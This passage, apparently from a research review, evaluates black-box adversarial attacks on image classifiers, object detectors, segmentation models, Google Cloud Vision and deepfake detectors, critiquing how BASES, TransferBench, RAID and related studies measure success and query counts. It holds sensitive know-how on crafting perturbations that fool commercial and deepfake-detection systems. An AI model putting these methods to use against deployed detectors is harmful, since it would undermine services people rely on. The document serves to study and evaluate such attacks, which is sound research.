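All these trials used real cameras or printed objects, but the researchers ran public detectors on the pictures. A company's own model differs because the attacker does not know its architecture, its training data or even its list of categories. Jiang and colleagues mention earlier attacks on commercial driver-assistance systems from Tesla and Mobileye, but these used brief phantom images rather than patterns trained on surrogates.

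For BASES, Cai and colleagues tested weight search on Google Cloud Vision in 2022. They used its label-detection service, which describes a whole image with a ranked list of labels, usually ten, and their scores. Despite the name, it does not locate objects. The test went as follows:

1. The researchers picked 100 photographs at random from those that the service labelled correctly.
2. They crafted perturbations on 20 public image classifiers, with a budget of 12.
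3. They counted an attack as successful if the label at the top of the list changed to any other label.

The attack succeeded on 91 of the 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. The reported figure for TREMBA, which searches over a generator's inputs, was 8 queries in a similar experiment.

The 91% success rate on 100 images has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The reported query average probably leaves out the nine failures, as in the BASES detector experiments. Counting each failure as 50 queries, the paper's general limit, would raise the average to about 7 per image. If the researchers set a lower limit for the commercial service, the average including failures would be between the reported figure and 7.

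Google's service was harder to attack than the classifiers the researchers ran themselves. On three public classifiers, untargeted attacks succeeded on at least 99.8% of images with 1.2 queries on average. Those attacks had a budget of 16, compared with 12 for the service, which explains some of the gap. The surrogates' categories also differ from Google's, so the attacker could not express the service's correct answer with the surrogates' labels.

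Success is easy to achieve under this definition. Google's labels cover objects, places, activities and species, and several can be true of one picture. If the top label for a photograph of a dog changed from "dog" to "mammal", the attack could count as a success, although "mammal" is also correct. A stricter test would require that no correct label remain. A control with random noise of the same strength would measure how often the top label changes without any attack.

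The result is weak evidence about object detection on a commercial service. For that task, the BASES paper shows example images made with perturbations from the classifier attack, but it gives no success rate. To measure one, a researcher would have to choose one object per photograph, record whether the service still returns a box for it, and report the success rate and number of queries with failures included. Relabelling would be harder to test because the attacker needs a target label from the service's own list.

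## Large benchmarks of ensemble attacks

The studies of detectors and segmentation models compare a few attacks on a few models, and the team that proposes an attack usually picks the models. A large benchmark runs many attacks on the same victim models under one set of rules, so its results depend less on a lucky choice of models.

### Ensemble attacks on image classifiers

Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*, built such a benchmark for ensemble attacks on image classifiers. It has 17 settings on two datasets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet. Every attack gets the same query allowance. The project's website lists 11 victim models, eight of them for ImageNet. The settings are of three kinds:

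- In homogeneous settings, the surrogates resemble the victim.
- In heterogeneous settings, the surrogates come from other model families.
- In robust settings, the victim is a model hardened against perturbations.

Brau and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had made ensemble attacks look too good. They list eight published methods. BASES, the method behind weight search, was originally tested with 20 surrogates, and the others with between 3 and 10.

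In the benchmark, the existing methods did worse than simple baselines in every kind of setting. Adjusting the surrogates' weights according to the victim's answers never improved on the naive average, which weights every surrogate equally. Brau and colleagues found that attackers did better when they kept the weights fixed and used the answers only to check whether an image had worked. The fixed-weight attack is close to the control that the BASES and detector experiments lack.

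Two other comparisons show that surrogates save queries, but not that changing the surrogates' weights saves any. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with fixed weights. Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations and found that query-based attacks that use surrogates, among which they count BASES, need fewer queries than those that do not. Cai and colleagues reported that BASES needed at least 30 times fewer queries than existing methods.

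The choice of surrogates mattered most. Ensembles that resembled the victim transferred well, but success rates fell sharply when the surrogates came from another family. Earlier work on classifiers found a similar pattern. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020), success usually jumped when the attacker added a model from the victim's own family. Tang (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, describes a large drop in success for existing methods when an ensemble of convolutional networks attacks a vision transformer.

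The benchmark reports the average number of queries over successful attacks. Like the BASES averages, this figure excludes queries spent on failed attacks, so it should be read alongside the success rate.

### Plain averaging on classifiers and on detectors

Plain averaging failed on detectors because the surrogates' losses differed by a factor of up to 60. This is consistent with the benchmark, because classifiers' losses share a scale. A classifier of any architecture that gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of 6.9. Equal weights are therefore already close to balanced for classifiers, and the counterpart of the naive average on detectors is the balanced ensemble.

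The search results are harder to reconcile. Against detectors, a balanced pair gained 21 percentage points from a five-query search, but against classifiers the search gained nothing over fixed weights. The search may correct an imbalance that remains between detectors after balancing and is absent between classifiers. However, the detector results fit better with a gain from extra images and longer PGD runs. If so, an attacker with fixed, balanced weights would gain about as much from five queries. The classifier benchmark cannot show which explanation is right for detectors.

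Averaging the surrogates' losses is not always the best way to craft the image either. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked each of seven models that judge whether an image is AI-generated, using the other six as surrogates. They compared PGD on the average loss with the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), which is designed for ensembles. The table shows the mean success rate (in percent) over the seven victims.

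| Perturbation budget | PGD on the average loss | CWA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| 16 | 81.7 | 89.6 |
| 32 | 88.7 | 89.5 |

At budgets 8 and 16, CWA was better on every victim, although one ResNet-50 model accounted for more than a third of the gain at budget 8. At budget 32, the two methods tied on average. Eddoubi and colleagues note that this differs from the finding of Brau's team, who tested 13 attacks, including CWA, and found that plain averaging did as well or better. The two studies are not fully independent, since they share two researchers, Maura Pintor and Battista Biggio.

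CWA uses no queries, so its advantage is evidence that it combines surrogates better but doesn't show whether using the victim model's outputs helps.

The RAID test is also less strict than its design suggests. Three of the seven models build on ResNet-50 and three on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, so leaving out one of these six still leaves two related models among the surrogates. Only the ConvNeXt model had no relative. With plain averaging at budget 8, the attack succeeded on 61% of images against ConvNeXt, on 59% on average against the ResNet-50 models and on 86% against the CLIP models. Having relatives among the surrogates therefore coincided with easier transfer only for the CLIP models.

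### Convolutional and transformer victims

Wang and colleagues tested transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-type images at a budget of 16. The targets included four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. They found that ensemble attacks do well consistently on convolutional networks but less consistently on transformers.

In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), a momentum attack crafted on four surrogates succeeded on 79% of images against VGG-19 and 78% against DenseNet-121, both convolutional networks. Its success rate was lower against transformers, at 30% for ViT-B and 34% for Swin-B.

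Attackers can close some of this gap by improving the gradient computation. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the momentum attack in the review averaged 50% on the other three convolutional networks and 23% on the transformers. GRA, a newer attack that also changes only how the gradient is computed, averaged 83% and 63%. This improvement is larger than many ensembles provide, and random resizing had a similar effect in attacks on segmentation models. An ensemble attack that uses a weak gradient step is therefore a poor test of what ensembles can do.

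*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* also reduces the memory use of ensembles, by picking a subset of the surrogates at each step so that the attacker never computes all the gradients at once. Using two of four surrogates per step lowered the average success rate from 45.2% to 44.4%, and cut the time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and the memory from 18.4 to 11.2 GB. If the same held for detectors, an attacker with one graphics card could use a larger and more varied set of models.

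### Hardened victims

All the detectors and segmentation models attacked in the 2023 experiments were public models that had not been trained to resist attacks. Such training can make classifiers much harder to attack. In *RobustBlack* (2024), LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded on 87% of images against an ordinary model and on 2% against a model trained on perturbed images with a 2020 defence.

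In the review by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, gradient-based attacks succeeded on 40 to 50% of images against an adversarially trained model. The two figures probably measure different things, because the review counts every misclassified image as a success. The rate barely changed between the weakest attack and most of the stronger ones, probably because the model misclassifies about 40% of these images without any attack. Counting only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack avoids this problem. For detectors, choosing the object to attack from the victim's detections on the clean image partly avoids it too.

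### Averages over 60 deepfake detectors

Benchmarks usually report the mean over many surrogate-victim pairs. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) measured how much variation between pairs such a mean can hide. A deepfake detector classifies a whole image as authentic or manipulated and does not locate objects.

The researchers trained 60 models, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated training images. They then used two attacks, at a budget of 8, to perturb 2,000 manipulated images on each model, and tested the perturbed images on the other 59. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and victim for each attack.

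On average, the first attack (AutoAttack, a standard bundle of methods) succeeded on 7% of images, and the second, which averages over small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, succeeded on 20%. These averages understate the victims' vulnerability. When the researchers took the most effective perturbation for each image and victim, the success rate was 64%, even after they had excluded every surrogate that shared the victim's backbone or had seen all of its manipulated training images.

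The 64% is an upper bound. Under the exclusion rule, 30 or 40 surrogates remain for each victim, and two attacks on each give 60 or 80 candidates per image. An attacker can't know which candidate is best without trying them on the victim, which could take dozens of queries. The figure therefore reflects both a well-chosen surrogate and many attempts.

The candidates also tend to fail on the same images. If each of 60 candidates had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would work on about 95% of images. Because the failures overlap, later attempts add fewer successes than one would expect from the first few, as they do on detectors.

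An attacker could also use queries to choose a surrogate instead of adjusting weights. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, describes a method that picks the most transferable model from a set by combining the victim's outputs with explanation techniques. The method would be worth testing on detectors, because it is uncertain which single surrogate is best for them.

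Mamede and colleagues also measured which shared properties help transfer, holding the others fixed. Under AutoAttack, sharing the exact backbone had the largest effect, raising the success rate by 22 percentage points. Under the other attack, sharing the kind of pretraining raised it by 21 points and sharing the training data by 19.

This is a reason for caution about the 2023 detector results, because those victims were trained on the same images as the surrogates. If training data matters as much for object detectors, a model that a company trained on its own images could be harder to fool than any of those victims, even if its architecture is familiar.

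### Replication on detectors and segmentation models

The 2023 ensemble attack on detectors and segmentation models has had much less outside testing than the attacks on classifiers. Three later evaluations include it, but none fully replicates it. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on object detectors, but the one result that Yahn quotes from their evaluation does not separate the effects of balancing, surrogates and queries. *SegTrans* and Liu and colleagues reran it on segmentation models, but neither tested the full method.

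BASES hid stop signs from detectors in 2022, but it is not independent evidence because Cai also led that study. Other teams' 2026 studies of thermal clothing and driving patches support the wider claim that several surrogates beat one. However, those studies used visible patterns, and neither used the victim model's responses to search for ensemble weights. The claims about queries on detectors and segmentation models therefore still rest mainly on one group's experiments.

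A detector version of TransferBench could fill much of this gap. The existing code gives each attack a victim, a set of surrogates, a perturbation budget and a query allowance, all of which carry over to detectors. The naive average would need balanced weights, or it would be far too weak as a baseline. The victims would also need to differ from the surrogates in training data as well as model family. A leave-one-family-out test on COCO models alone would miss the effect of training data, which was about as large as the effect of architecture among the deepfake detectors.
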